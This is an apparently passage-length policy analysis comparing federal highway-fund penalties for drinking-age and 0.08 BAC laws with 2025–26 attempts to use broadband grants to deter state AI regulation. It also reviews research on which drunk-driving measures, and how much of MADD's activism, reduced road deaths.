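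### Grants for 0.08, then penalties

The 0.08 limit allows a better comparison of grants and withholding, because Congress tried first one and then the other to get states to adopt the same law. In March 1998 President Clinton called for a national limit of 0.08, and the next day the Senate passed a bill to withhold highway money from states without one. One of its sponsors was Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey, who had also sponsored the drinking-age penalty. The bill never became law, and in June Congress settled for grants. Clinton said he was "deeply disappointed".

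The grants came to $500 million over six years, rising from $55 million in 1998 to $110 million in 2003, according to *Operation of Motor Vehicles by Intoxicated Persons* (1998), a joint rule by NHTSA and the Federal Highway Administration. States could spend the money on any highway project and did not have to add any of their own. In October 2000 Congress added the penalty it had left out two years earlier, to take effect in October 2003.

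NHTSA and FHWA's *Operation of Motor Vehicles by Intoxicated Persons* (2003), a later notice under the same title, gives the date of each state's law. Counting states that had enacted a qualifying law produces this sequence:

| Date | States with a 0.08 law | Federal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 1998 | 16 | None |
| October 2000 | 18 | Grants |
| October 2002 | 33 | Grants, plus a penalty due in October 2003 |
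| 2004 | 50 | Penalty |

Only Texas and Kentucky passed qualifying laws in the first 28 months of the grants, and Kentucky's took effect in October 2000. Rhode Island also adopted a 0.08 limit, but its law did not meet the federal criteria. The notice credits the grants in that period with new laws in Texas and Washington, but Washington enacted its law in March 1998, before the grants existed. In the two years after Congress enacted the penalty, 15 states passed qualifying laws.

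The design of the grants helps explain why they achieved so little. Fifteen states qualified in the first year without changing anything, so much of the money rewarded laws that already existed. The total was also fixed, so each new state reduced the others' shares. In fiscal year 2000, 17 states and the District of Columbia were eligible to share $80 million, an average of about $4.4 million each. If every state had joined by 2003, the average would have been close to $2 million. A penalty, by contrast, stays the same size however many states comply, and it takes away money that a highway department has already planned to spend.

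Louisiana's timing is the best evidence that the penalty mattered. Its legislature passed a 0.08 law in June 2001 but set it to take effect on 30 September 2003, the day before the penalty began. The state gave up a grant for 2002 and kept its old limit for as long as it could without losing highway funds. A legislature persuaded by the safety research would probably not have waited more than two years.

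Other influences were also at work. NHTSA published several favourable studies of 0.08 laws between 1999 and 2001, and officials estimated that a nationwide limit would save hundreds of lives a year. The grants also continued until 2003, so the 15 states faced both a reward and a threat, and nobody can tell from the dates how the threat would have worked alone. Some legislatures may have held back before 2000 because they expected Congress to try again. But the states most willing to lower the limit had presumably done so by 1998, which makes the speed with which the more reluctant ones changed more impressive.

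### What a reluctant state stood to lose

Suppose a state receives $200 million a year from the highway programmes covered by the penalties. The two laws covered slightly different programmes, so a real state would have had a different base for each. With the same base, and no change in the state's law, the sums are these:

| Year of penalty | Drinking age: withheld | 0.08 limit: withheld | 0.08 limit: earlier money lost for good |
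|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $4 million | None |
| 2 | $20 million | $8 million | None |
| 3 | $20 million | $12 million | None |
| 4 | $20 million | $16 million | None |
| 5 | $20 million | $16 million | $4 million |
| 6 | $20 million | $16 million | $8 million |

The 0.08 columns follow the withholding schedule in NHTSA's *0.08 BAC Sanction* (2001), which starts at 2 percent in fiscal year 2004 and rises by two percentage points a year to 8 percent. The state had four years to recover each year's withheld money. If its law was in effect by 1 October 2007, it got back the full $40 million. Otherwise, in fiscal year 2008 it permanently lost the $4 million withheld in fiscal year 2004, and the government withheld another $16 million.

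The drinking-age law was harsher. A state that complied late could recover the $30 million from the first two years, but only until the funds expired, which took up to three more years depending on the programme. From fiscal year 1989, the state immediately and permanently lost any money the government withheld.

The later design gave legislators a reason to act even after missing the deadline. In the third year, passing a 0.08 law would have returned $24 million to the state and prevented the next deduction. From 1989, a late change under the drinking-age law could only stop further losses.

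### South Dakota's challenge

South Dakota allowed 19-year-olds to buy beer with up to 3.2 percent alcohol, and it sued the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, to keep both its beer law and its highway money. The Supreme Court ruled against the state by seven votes to two in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The Court did not decide whether Congress could impose a national drinking age directly. It held that Congress could encourage one through spending, subject to four conditions:

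1. The spending must serve the general welfare. Courts mostly leave that judgement to Congress, and the danger of young people driving across state lines to drink easily met the test.
2. Congress must state the condition clearly, so that states know what they are agreeing to. The 1984 law named an age, a percentage and a date.
3. The condition must relate to the purpose of the federal money. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that one of the main purposes of highway funds was safe interstate travel, which a uniform drinking age would serve.
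4. The condition must not require a state to violate the Constitution. Congress could not, for example, pay states to inflict cruel and unusual punishments. South Dakota relied on its powers over alcohol under the Twenty-first Amendment, but raising the drinking age would not have violated anyone's constitutional rights.

Rehnquist added that an offer of money could be coercive enough to amount to compulsion. South Dakota risked losing 5 percent of certain highway funds, which he considered relatively mild encouragement.

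Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted the four conditions but thought the law failed the third. She argued that the drinking age stopped teenagers from drinking even when they did not plan to drive, and that teenagers were only a small part of the drunk-driving problem. In her view, Congress could require that highways built with its money be safe, but it could not use that money to regulate other parts of a state's social and economic life. The other dissenter, Justice William Brennan, thought the Twenty-first Amendment reserved to the states the power to set the drinking age.

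O'Connor's objection has some force, because a 20-year-old who drinks at home endangers nobody on the road. But the border problem was real, and Congress could not have solved it by regulating only teenagers who planned to drive. The 0.08 limit would have been easier to defend, even on O'Connor's view, because it applies only to drivers.

### When pressure becomes coercion

The warning about coercion had little practical effect for 25 years, until the Court applied it to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). The act expanded Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes. A state that refused the expansion could lose all its existing Medicaid money, and seven justices found this threat unconstitutional. The Court let the government withhold only the expansion money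 from states that declined.

Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the highway funds in *Dole* came to less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget, while the threatened Medicaid money was more than 10 percent of the average state's budget. He called the Medicaid threat "a gun to the head". He also reasoned that the expansion was a new programme, and that Congress was using money for the old one to force states into it.

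The Court did not say where between those percentages coercion begins, but the penalties in the worked example would fall well short of it. If the state had an annual budget of $10 billion, it could lose at most 0.2 percent of that budget in a year under the drinking-age law and 0.16 percent under the 0.08 law. Evidently, a penalty can change a state's law even when it is far smaller than the one that troubled Roberts.

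### Broadband money and state AI laws

The highway penalties punished states for not passing a safety law. Since 2025, federal politicians have tried to use money in the opposite way on AI, with proposals that would punish states for passing one. Their aim is *preemption*, meaning that federal policy overrides or blocks state law.

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. In June 2025 Republican senators tried to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that in the final drafts only states that accepted a share of $500 million in additional broadband money would have risked their BEAD funds. Congress had once offered states the same amount, $500 million, for 0.08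 laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. As far as federal law allowed, states on the list were to lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after building networks. Other agencies were to consider whether they could require states receiving discretionary grants to have no conflicting AI laws, or to promise not to enforce them while receiving the money.

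The order also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. A leaked draft had singled out California's SB 53, the law on the most advanced models, and dismissed catastrophic risk as "purely speculative". The final version dropped both passages, though Bullock still thought SB 53 was a probable target. The final order also said that the White House's proposals to Congress should leave child-safety laws alone, but made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. Although the child-safety exception did not cover the lawsuits or the funding conditions, it indicates which state laws the administration found politically hard to attack.

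### The AI conditions and the Dole test

The Senate's 2025 proposal would have met most of the *Dole* conditions. Congress itself would have imposed the funding condition, and a state could have protected its existing funds by refusing the new money. The proposal was weakest on the link between AI laws and broadband.

The executive order has a more basic problem, because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress. Bullock argues that Congress set a formula for distributing the broadband money and did not authorise the Commerce Department to withhold it to promote unrelated policies.

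The order also gives states less clear notice than the highway laws did. States joined the broadband programme long before anyone told them that an AI law might cost them money, and a legislature can't tell whether its bill is "onerous" until Commerce publishes the list. Legislatures considering a 0.08 law had three years' notice and six written criteria, which were specific enough for officials to explain why the laws of Massachusetts and South Carolina, which let a court infer drunkenness from a reading of 0.08, did not qualify.

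The order connects AI with broadband by asserting that a patchwork of state rules threatens BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that will run on them. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans would not hinder anyone laying cable. O'Connor thought the link between teenage drinking and road safety was too loose, but it was closer than this one, because drunk teenagers did crash on federally funded roads.

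The administration has less trouble with the other conditions. A state that declines to regulate AI doesn't violate anyone's constitutional rights. On coercion, about $21 billion remains for 56 states and territories, an average of $375 million each. For a state with a $10 billion budget, that would be 3.75 percent of one year's spending, between the shares in the two Supreme Court cases. But it is a single payment, whereas Medicaid money arrives every year and pays for medical care. A court that wanted to strike down the order would have easier grounds than these.

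In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a similar attempt by the Transportation Department, which had required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. The judge ruled that the department had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions. States challenging conditions on broadband grants would face an extra obstacle, because the BEAD statute exempts the programme from the usual law on arbitrary agency decisions and lets courts overturn its decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock sees plausible arguments on both sides about whether states could get around these provisions.

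### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

The threat remained vague for most of 2026. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January, but the Commerce Department missed its March deadlines for the list of onerous laws and the broadband rules, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports. This also delayed the Federal Communications Commission, which was supposed to consider a national AI disclosure standard within 90 days of the list. The list was still missing in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

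In September the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, opened a new round of network building with part of the remaining money. It left other uses to later guidance, in which it will also have to name the states barred because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance at the end of the month. The delay affects states whether or not they regulate AI. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican who wanted the leftover money for purposes such as farm technology, did not mention AI laws when she welcomed the new round in Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

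California's experience with another BEAD condition suggests that, if NTIA does name states, even a rich one may take the money and fight about the conditions afterwards. BEAD's terms require states to stop enforcing net neutrality rules, which make internet providers treat all websites equally. Bullock quotes two commentators who predicted in 2025 that rich states such as California could refuse broadband money and keep their technology laws, while small rural states could not. But in November 2026 California became the last state to join, accepting $1.4 billion while disputing the terms and promising to stand by its net neutrality law (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the agency did not change its position.

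The administration's other efforts had not produced a court ruling either. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law could override a law like Colorado's AI Act, which targets discrimination by algorithms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker one based on giving people notice, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may not explain the change, because Governor Jared Polis had long criticised the original law, though he signed it, and had even supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

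Elsewhere the pressure had limited effect. Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026) describes how lawmakers of both parties kept regulating AI. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that had enacted AI legislation by the middle of the year. It suggests that federal efforts may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the number of laws. The highway penalties had a published rule and a known date, which the broadband threat lacked. A cautious legislator might still avoid a bill that could cost the state money, but that kind of deterrence would be hard to detect.

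### What a condition for AI safety could attach to

A future Congress could use the same method to promote AI safety. Bullock puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Under *Dole*, though, any condition would have to relate to the purpose of the grant it is attached to.

Suitable grants are easy to find for present AI harms. Congress could require states that receive federal money for classroom technology to set safety standards for the chatbots their schools provide. It could also require states that receive cybersecurity grants to report attacks that used AI. Each condition would protect the people or systems the grant was meant to help, much as reducing drunk driving makes federally funded highways safer.

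Catastrophic risk has no obvious equivalent of highway money. States don't train advanced models, and private companies pay for most of the data centres that do. The closest might be federal support for power lines serving large data centres, if states had to require safety audits of models trained there to get it. Even that would reach only the states that wanted the data centres, and a developer could build somewhere else. Highway money gave Congress leverage over all the states at once because almost every state needed it every year.

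A president who favoured AI safety could try to move faster by copying the 2025 executive order with the opposite aim, but the new order would have the same legal defects. If the courts stop the current administration from using broadband money in this way, as some advocates hope, the ruling would probably also bind a friendlier administration.

### States or companies

Congress used the states to reach drunk drivers because there were millions of drivers and the states had the police, courts and licensing offices to deal with them. The most advanced AI systems come from a handful of companies that sell across the country, so Congress could regulate them directly under its power over interstate commerce. A House draft of June 2026 would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer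 Protections for Three Years* (2026). For catastrophic risk, direct regulation is more sensible than persuading 50 legislatures to pass the same law. The federal government could also put safety requirements into its contracts with those companies.

States would still matter, because they are better placed to deal with many present harms, which arise in schools, clinics and homes under state law, and because they can act before Congress does. Sixteen states had adopted a 0.08 limit before Congress offered any money for it, and researchers at Boston University tested the limit by comparing the first five with neighbouring states that kept 0.10. If Congress had banned state limits below 0.10 in 1983, it would have had much less evidence for a national standard in 2000. This argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, where there are no deaths to compare, but states can still find out whether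 audits and incident reports are practical, and which ones companies treat as a formality.

The drunk-driving laws allowed this kind of experiment because they set a minimum. The 1998 rule said that a limit of 0.07 would also qualify, and Utah later lowered its limit to 0.05 without penalty. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would therefore restrict the kind of state law aimed at catastrophic risk but leave in place state protections for minors, the kind of law that bereaved families have won.

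Trahan proposed a change to the bill in November 2026, shortly after the Democrats won the House. Broadband Breakfast reports that under what Trahan calls "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. That would bring the bill closer to the 0.08 model, but the test would be harder to apply. A limit of 0.05 is clearly stricter than one of 0.08. But if a state required more frequent audits than the federal law while letting companies choose their own auditors, a court would have to decide which law was more protective.

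## Which measures reduced deaths, and how much the movement contributed

Drunk-driving deaths fell by about half after 1982, while Congress was pushing every state towards a drinking age of 21 and a blood alcohol limit of 0.08. Brown and Russell cite a list of causes that James Fell of NHTSA drew up in 1994: public awareness, tougher laws and enforcement, the higher drinking age, alternatives such as designated drivers, fewer young drivers and less drinking per person. Cars also became safer in the same years. Any of these could have reduced deaths, and because they overlapped, we can't tell from the national totals how much each contributed.

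### Comparing states that acted at different times

States passed their laws in different years, which gives researchers something to compare. Suppose road deaths among young people fall by 20 percent in a state that raises its drinking age and by 12 percent in a state that doesn't. The 12 percent presumably reflects safer cars, the economy and other national influences, so the law gets credit for the remaining eight points. With every state and many years of data, the comparison becomes a regression. Miron and Tetelbaum (2009), in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, use this one:

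*ln[r / (1 − r)] = b₁ × drinking age + b₂ × other influences + state trend + state effect + year effect + error*

Here *r* is the share of 18- to 20-year-olds killed on the roads in a given state and year. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as long rural roads. The state trend allows each state to improve at its own pace, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected every state at once. Because *r* is tiny, a *b₁* of −0.08 means about 8 percent fewer deaths.

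Several things can bias the result. States tend to pass strict laws when their residents are already turning against drunk driving, so the estimated effect of the law includes the effect of changing attitudes. Eisenberg (2003) tested for this in data from every state for 1982 to 2000 by checking whether deaths "responded" to a law before it took effect. States also pass laws close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. California lowered its limit to 0.08 on 1 January 1990 and began suspending licences before conviction on 1 July, so California DMV (1995) had only six months of data in which one law was in force without the other. Finally, a state may act after several unusually bad years, when deaths would have dropped back anyway.

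The year effect makes MADD's contribution hard to judge because it removes anything that changed in every state at once, including any change in national attitudes caused by a mother speaking on television. Controlling for it helps a study isolate the effect of a state law but makes the study less able to detect the effect of a national movement.

### The drinking age

Most research supports the drinking age of 21. According to *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, alcohol-related crashes rose by 10 percent when states lowered their drinking ages, and alcohol-related crashes among people under 21 fell by an average of 16 percent when states raised them. Public Health Law Research's *Setting Minimum Legal Drinking Age 21 Years* summarises a review in which 52 measures of crashes showed a significant fall with a drinking age of 21, and two showed a rise. But counting studies gives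 flawed ones the same weight as good ones, and many of these studies covered only one state or one year. NHTSA estimated that the laws had saved 21,887 lives by the end of 2002.

Jeffrey Miron, an economist at Harvard, and Elina Tetelbaum, then a law student at Yale, challenged the consensus on the drinking age. They started from a 1999 study in which the economist Thomas Dee found that raising it had reduced traffic deaths among young people by at least 9 percent. Miron and Tetelbaum reproduced this result, then extended the data to 2005 and accounted for miles driven and 0.08 blood-alcohol laws, and found a reduction of 8 percent. They then grouped the states by when they had raised the drinking age.

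| States included | Change in road deaths at ages 18–20 |
|---|---|
| All | −8% |
| Those that moved to 21 in 1983 or later | −7% |
| Those that moved in 1984 or later | −6%, not significant |
| Those that moved in 1985 or later | −1%, not significant |
| All except Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey | −3.5%, not significant |

The national result depended heavily on four states that had raised their drinking ages before Congress threatened to withhold highway money. Even among the early states, deaths fell by about 17 percent in the year of the change, but most of that drop disappeared within two years. If Miron and Tetelbaum are right, the highway penalty led the reluctant states to raise their drinking ages but didn't save lives there.

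Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The margin of error for the late states runs from an 8 percent fall to a 7 percent rise, so the estimate can't rule out the effect found for the country as a whole. They counted all road deaths, including those in crashes that didn't involve alcohol, which makes an effect on drunk-driving deaths harder to detect. They also found that raising the drinking age, even to 19, was associated with roughly 8 to 11 percent more deaths among drivers aged 17 and under. They suggest that police who had to watch 20-year-olds may have watched 17-year-olds less closely, but such an odd result may also mean that their model left out something else. At least one of the two also thought the federal law was unconstitutional whether or not it saved lives.

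Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin compared death rates just before and just after people turn 21, a method that doesn't depend on when states changed their laws. People a month apart in age are much alike, except that those who have turned 21 can legally buy alcohol, so legal access is the most likely cause of any jump in deaths at that birthday. In their earlier work, they found that the overall death rate rose by 9 percent at 21 and the rate of deaths in motor vehicle accidents by 14 percent.

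*The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011) combined this approach with evidence from the states' law changes to estimate the effect of returning the drinking age to 18. Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011) reports the estimate as about eight more deaths a year, from all causes, for every 100,000 people in the age group. With roughly 13 million Americans aged 18 to 20, that is about 1,000 more deaths a year.

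Miron and Tetelbaum object that deaths might jump at whatever age drinking becomes legal, so a lower age would make the same deaths happen earlier without adding to them. The birthday comparison can't test this alone, because nobody in the data could drink legally at 18. That also takes evidence from states that changed their laws, and the two sides interpret much the same history differently.

The argument became public in 2008, when college presidents launched the Amethyst Initiative to call for reconsidering the drinking age. More than 100 presidents eventually signed. They argued that the limit led to more dangerous drinking than a lower one would, presumably because students who can't drink in a bar drink in private. According to Boston University, William DeJong, who had earlier worked on Harvard's designated-driver campaign, replied with a research review titled "Case Closed," which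 concluded that the law was saving lives.

That title is too confident about the size of the effect but probably right about its direction. For the presidents to be right, their mechanism would have to prevent more deaths than easier access causes, and the jump in deaths at 21 suggests that easier access is deadly. Several hundred lives saved a year seems a reasonable estimate. NHTSA's running total is more precise than the research supports.

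### The 0.08 limit

The evidence for the 0.08 limit is less settled. The Boston University comparison of neighbouring states linked the limit to a 16 percent fall in the proportion of fatal crashes that killed a driver at 0.08 or above. But Rothberg (1998) warned in *Drunk Driving*, a review for Congress, that choosing different comparison states could change the result. Another early study took six measures of drinking drivers in fatal crashes in each of five states. Only nine of the 30 results showed a significant fall, though most of the others showed a fall that was not significant.

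Opponents asked how lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 could save many lives when so few dangerous drivers fell between the two. Rothberg reports that in 1996 an estimated 928 drivers in fatal crashes had a BAC of 0.08 or 0.09, while 4,783 were at 0.20 or above. A lower limit can have a large effect only if it changes the behaviour of people who would otherwise have gone well past 0.10. Supporters thought it would, because drinkers might stop a round earlier, police might be readier to arrest a driver who seemed close to the old limit, and prosecutors might stop bargaining away cases at 0.10.

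Studies using many states and years disagree about whether 0.08 laws reduced traffic deaths. Dee (2001), in *Does Setting Limits Save Lives?*, estimated that the laws reduced deaths by about 7 percent and that a nationwide limit would save about 1,200 lives a year. Freeman (2007), in *Drunk Driving Legislation and Traffic Fatalities*, used data up to 2004, by which time the reluctant states had also changed their laws. Freeman found no reduction, either in states that acted before the federal pressure or in those that acted because of it. Eisenberg's timing test suggested that the usual estimates were too high, but the law still appeared to work.

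The limit most likely had a small benefit. Congress had better evidence that withholding money would make states adopt the limit than it had about how many lives the limit would save.

### Licences, young drivers and checkpoints

The evidence that administrative licence revocation reduces deaths has held up better than the evidence for the 0.08 limit. Freeman found that revocation reduced deaths but found no effect from the 0.08 limit. In *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*, a study for NHTSA, Dang (2008) associated revocation with 8 percent fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes. Revocation suits *general deterrence*, which is prevention through the public's fear of being caught, because the state suspends the licence at arrest. A driver who might persuade a jury to acquit has little hope of avoiding the suspension.

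The evidence for zero-tolerance laws, which set a blood alcohol limit of 0.02 or lower for drivers under 21, is also fairly consistent. Dang associated them with a 15 percent fall in young drunk drivers in fatal crashes, on top of the effect of the drinking age, and Eisenberg found them effective too. Without these laws, people too young to buy alcohol could have several drinks and still drive legally under the adult limit.

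At a sobriety checkpoint, police stop drivers at a fixed place and look for signs of drinking, so even drunk drivers who drive carefully risk detection. CDC's reviewers concluded in 2002 that checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by about a fifth. Dang found no connection between checkpoints and drunk driving across the country, but the available data recorded only the year each state first allowed checkpoints, and a state could allow them but rarely run one. Publicity matters too, because a checkpoint nobody has heard about can deter only the drivers who encounter it.

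### Dividing up the national decline

Dang tried to account for the whole trend by examining what made drivers in fatal crashes more or less likely to have a BAC of 0.08 or more, using data on about 1.4 million drivers from 1982 to 2005. Comparing drunk drivers with sober ones removes most of the effect of safer cars.

The share of drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or above fell from 35 percent in 1982 to 20 percent in 1997, then stayed there. Dang modeled the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of drunk drivers to other drivers, so that the effects of separate influences could be added together. To isolate the effect of the laws, Dang compared the model's prediction under the actual laws with its prediction if every state had kept its 1981 laws.

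| Influence, 1982–1998 | Change in log-odds | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Who was driving, and when and where they crashed | −0.351 | 52% |
| Less beer per person | −0.026 | 4% |
| Five kinds of state law | −0.301 | 44% |

The population was getting older. Drivers in fatal crashes are most likely to be drunk at about age 22, and the oldest baby boomers turned 35 in 1982 and the youngest in 1999. More women were also driving, and women drive drunk less often than men. Women's average yearly mileage rose by 59 percent between 1983 and 1995, compared with 19 percent for men.

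Dang calls the 52 percent "demographic", but it includes the time of day, the day of the week and the type of road. The label probably overstates the effect of demography. Drunk driving happens mostly at night, so a campaign or law that keeps drunk people off the road reduces fatal crashes at night. The model would then attribute some of that reduction to the time of day instead of the campaign or law.

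The share for laws could also be wrong. Dang's model has no term for the year or the state, so a general change in attitudes during the 1980s would show up as an effect of whatever laws were spreading at the time. For example, Dang associates the drinking age with a 47 percent fall in drunk drivers under 21 in fatal crashes, far more than Dee or Miron and Tetelbaum found for deaths. The counts differ because Dang looked only at drunk drivers, but Dang's estimate must also include the effects of school programmes, advertising and anything else that affected teenagers more than adults.

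Dang wanted to include activism directly, but had no yearly count of MADD and SADD chapters in each state. Dang also acknowledges that enforcement and publicity produced part of the effect the study attributes to laws. The 44 percent is therefore better understood as the combined effect of the laws and much of what accompanied them, including an unknown amount from MADD.

### MADD's effect in California

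The most direct attempt to separate MADD's effect from that of the laws was a study of California. In January 1982 the state made driving at 0.10 an offence in itself, increased the penalties and required more uniform sentences. *A Time Series Evaluation of the General Deterrent Effects* (Rogers and Schoenig, 1989) looked for a break in the trend of alcohol-related crashes when MADD was founded in 1980 and again when the laws took effect.

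They found that crashes fell after each, with a larger drop in injury crashes than in fatal ones. Brown and Russell report that the effect dating from MADD's founding was larger than the effect of the laws. They quote a later journal article by Rogers and Schoenig, which suggested that publicity and social change before 1982 had triggered most of the drop that followed the laws. In their official summary, Rogers and Schoenig credit both influences without ranking them.

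Other research somewhat supports the idea that the laws did little by themselves. *The Impact of Recent Changes in California Drinking Driving Laws* found no deterrent effect on fatal accidents in the first year, though its results for injury accidents and for early 1983 qualified that finding.

But Rogers and Schoenig's analysis represents MADD only by a date, so anything else that began to reduce drunk driving in California in 1980, such as the early-1980s recession, would look like an effect of MADD. The effects of MADD and of the new laws also overlap. MADD was campaigning for tougher laws, and news that they were coming may have frightened drivers before any legislator voted.

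Eisenberg looked for an effect of MADD across all the states and found none, but thought the measure of MADD's presence might have been too crude to detect one. Yanovitzky's analysis of news coverage suggests that the movement helped put drunk driving on the media's agenda, but had no more influence there than policy-makers did. Policy-makers then tended to adopt the solutions that the coverage had promoted.

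A movement might also make a law more effective by building local support for it. Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that the first states to raise the drinking age may have responded to grassroots concern or put more effort into enforcement. If so, the same law may have worked better in New Jersey, where it had local support, than in a state that acted to avoid losing highway money. MADD can't take all the credit for support in the early states, though, because Michigan had moved to 21 by the end of 1978 and Illinois by January 1980, before Lightner's daughter died.

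### The prediction of a symbolic victory

In 1983, the sociologists Ritchey and Daniels predicted that MADD would win only symbolic victories. Brown and Russell report that the two sociologists thought MADD was unlikely to bring about a lasting fall in alcohol-related deaths, reduce drunk driving by young people or problem drinkers, or produce a lasting change in public attitudes.

They were wrong about most of these outcomes. Deaths fell and stayed lower, young drivers improved most, and drunk driving did not become respectable again. The movement's success was more than symbolic, since it left behind licence suspensions and a higher drinking age, but this doesn't show that MADD caused these outcomes.

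Their doubts about problem drinkers have held up better. The average BAC of arrested drivers fell from about 0.19 to 0.16, which Brown and Russell take as evidence that heavy drinkers changed too. But when police make more arrests, they catch more people only just over the limit, which lowers the average even if the heaviest drinkers don't change.

### Organising a town

MADD's chapters are hard to evaluate because they formed wherever someone started one. Researchers have had more success evaluating local programmes that began on a known date. Shults, Elder and colleagues (2009) reviewed six US programmes in *Effectiveness of Multicomponent Programs with Community Mobilization for Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. In each, a local coalition helped choose or run the measures and stayed involved throughout. All six tried to limit access to alcohol and encouraged responsible serving by training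 bar staff or taking similar steps. Five also used checkpoints.

Five of the studies produced results that the reviewers could express as percentages:

| Crashes measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Fatal crashes, one programme | −42% |
| Fatal crashes, another programme | −9% |
| Injury crashes | −10% |
| Crashes among drivers aged 16–20 | −45% |
| Late-night and weekend single-vehicle crashes among men under 30 | No change |

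The sixth found small reductions in injury crashes among drivers under the drinking age. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some studies measured crashes involving alcohol and others used stand-ins such as nighttime crashes.

The Massachusetts programme gave each of six cities $70,000 a year, about a dollar per resident, and half of that paid for a full-time coordinator. Researchers compared these cities with five others that had also submitted good applications, so enthusiasm for the idea can't easily explain the difference between the two groups. In Woonsocket, Rhode Island, where a part-time organiser mobilised support, the change in young men's crashes was no better than in the comparison towns. That estimate was imprecise, though, and late-night crashes of all kinds fell by 16 percent relative to those towns.

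Shults and colleagues judged the evidence strong, but it applies to whole packages of measures, so nobody can say what the coalitions would have achieved without the checkpoints. The programmes also had grants and professional evaluators, which a typical MADD chapter lacked. Like MADD, they had residents who kept asking whether the police and the bars were doing their part. The federal Alcohol Safety Action Projects of the 1970s, which had less consistent results, did not focus on recruiting such people.

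### Other countries

Countries without a movement comparable to MADD did no worse than the United States at reducing drunk driving in the 1980s, which suggests that the American decline did not depend on MADD. *Worldwide Trends in Alcohol and Drug Impaired Driving* (Sweedler et al., 2004) reports that drinking and driving fell during that decade by about 50 percent in Britain, 32 percent in Australia, 28 percent in Canada and 26 percent in the United States. Each country measured the problem differently, so the ranking means little, but the American decline was plainly not exceptional.

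Britain and Canada already had a limit of 0.08, and Australian states had begun testing drivers at random, whereas American police needed some reason to suspect drinking before they could test a driver. Some of the same background changes, such as an ageing population, also occurred abroad. Victims' groups existed in these countries too, especially in Canada, so none of them shows what happens without activism. But Britain had the largest fall without any group on MADD's scale.

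Drunk driving could therefore decline without a movement, but the United States may have needed one for the decline to come when it did. A British government with a majority in Parliament could set an alcohol limit for the whole country, while American reformers had to persuade 50 legislatures, many of which had done little in response to the federal findings of 1968. MADD probably contributed most by getting laws passed sooner and pressing officials to enforce them. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how many lives this saved.

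Supporters of MADD nevertheless sometimes credit it with saving 300,000 lives. Assuming that deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 1982 level gives a number of that size. On the narrower official count, 21,113 people died in 1982 and 10,196 in 2019, so this method counts 10,917 lives as saved in 2019 alone. The yearly differences since 1982 add up to roughly 300,000 by the early 2020s.

The estimate of 300,000 deaths avoided gives the movement credit for airbags, the ageing of the baby boomers and every police patrol. If Dang's 44 percent applied to the whole period, all the laws together would account for about 130,000 of those deaths avoided, and MADD for an unknown part of that. On the other hand, Americans drive much more than they did in 1982, so deaths might have risen if nothing had been done. The figure is an advocate's estimate of how much the country improved, and it can't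 show how much of the improvement was due to the movement.

### Why progress stopped

Dang's model also explains why the improvement stalled in the late 1990s. The last baby boomers turned 35, and women came to make up half of all licensed drivers. An effective law keeps drunk driving at its new level, but reducing it further takes new measures, and legislators were running out of laws to pass. Of the 255 possible laws (five kinds in 50 states and the District of Columbia), 36 were in force in 1982, 204 in 1997 and 245 in 2005.

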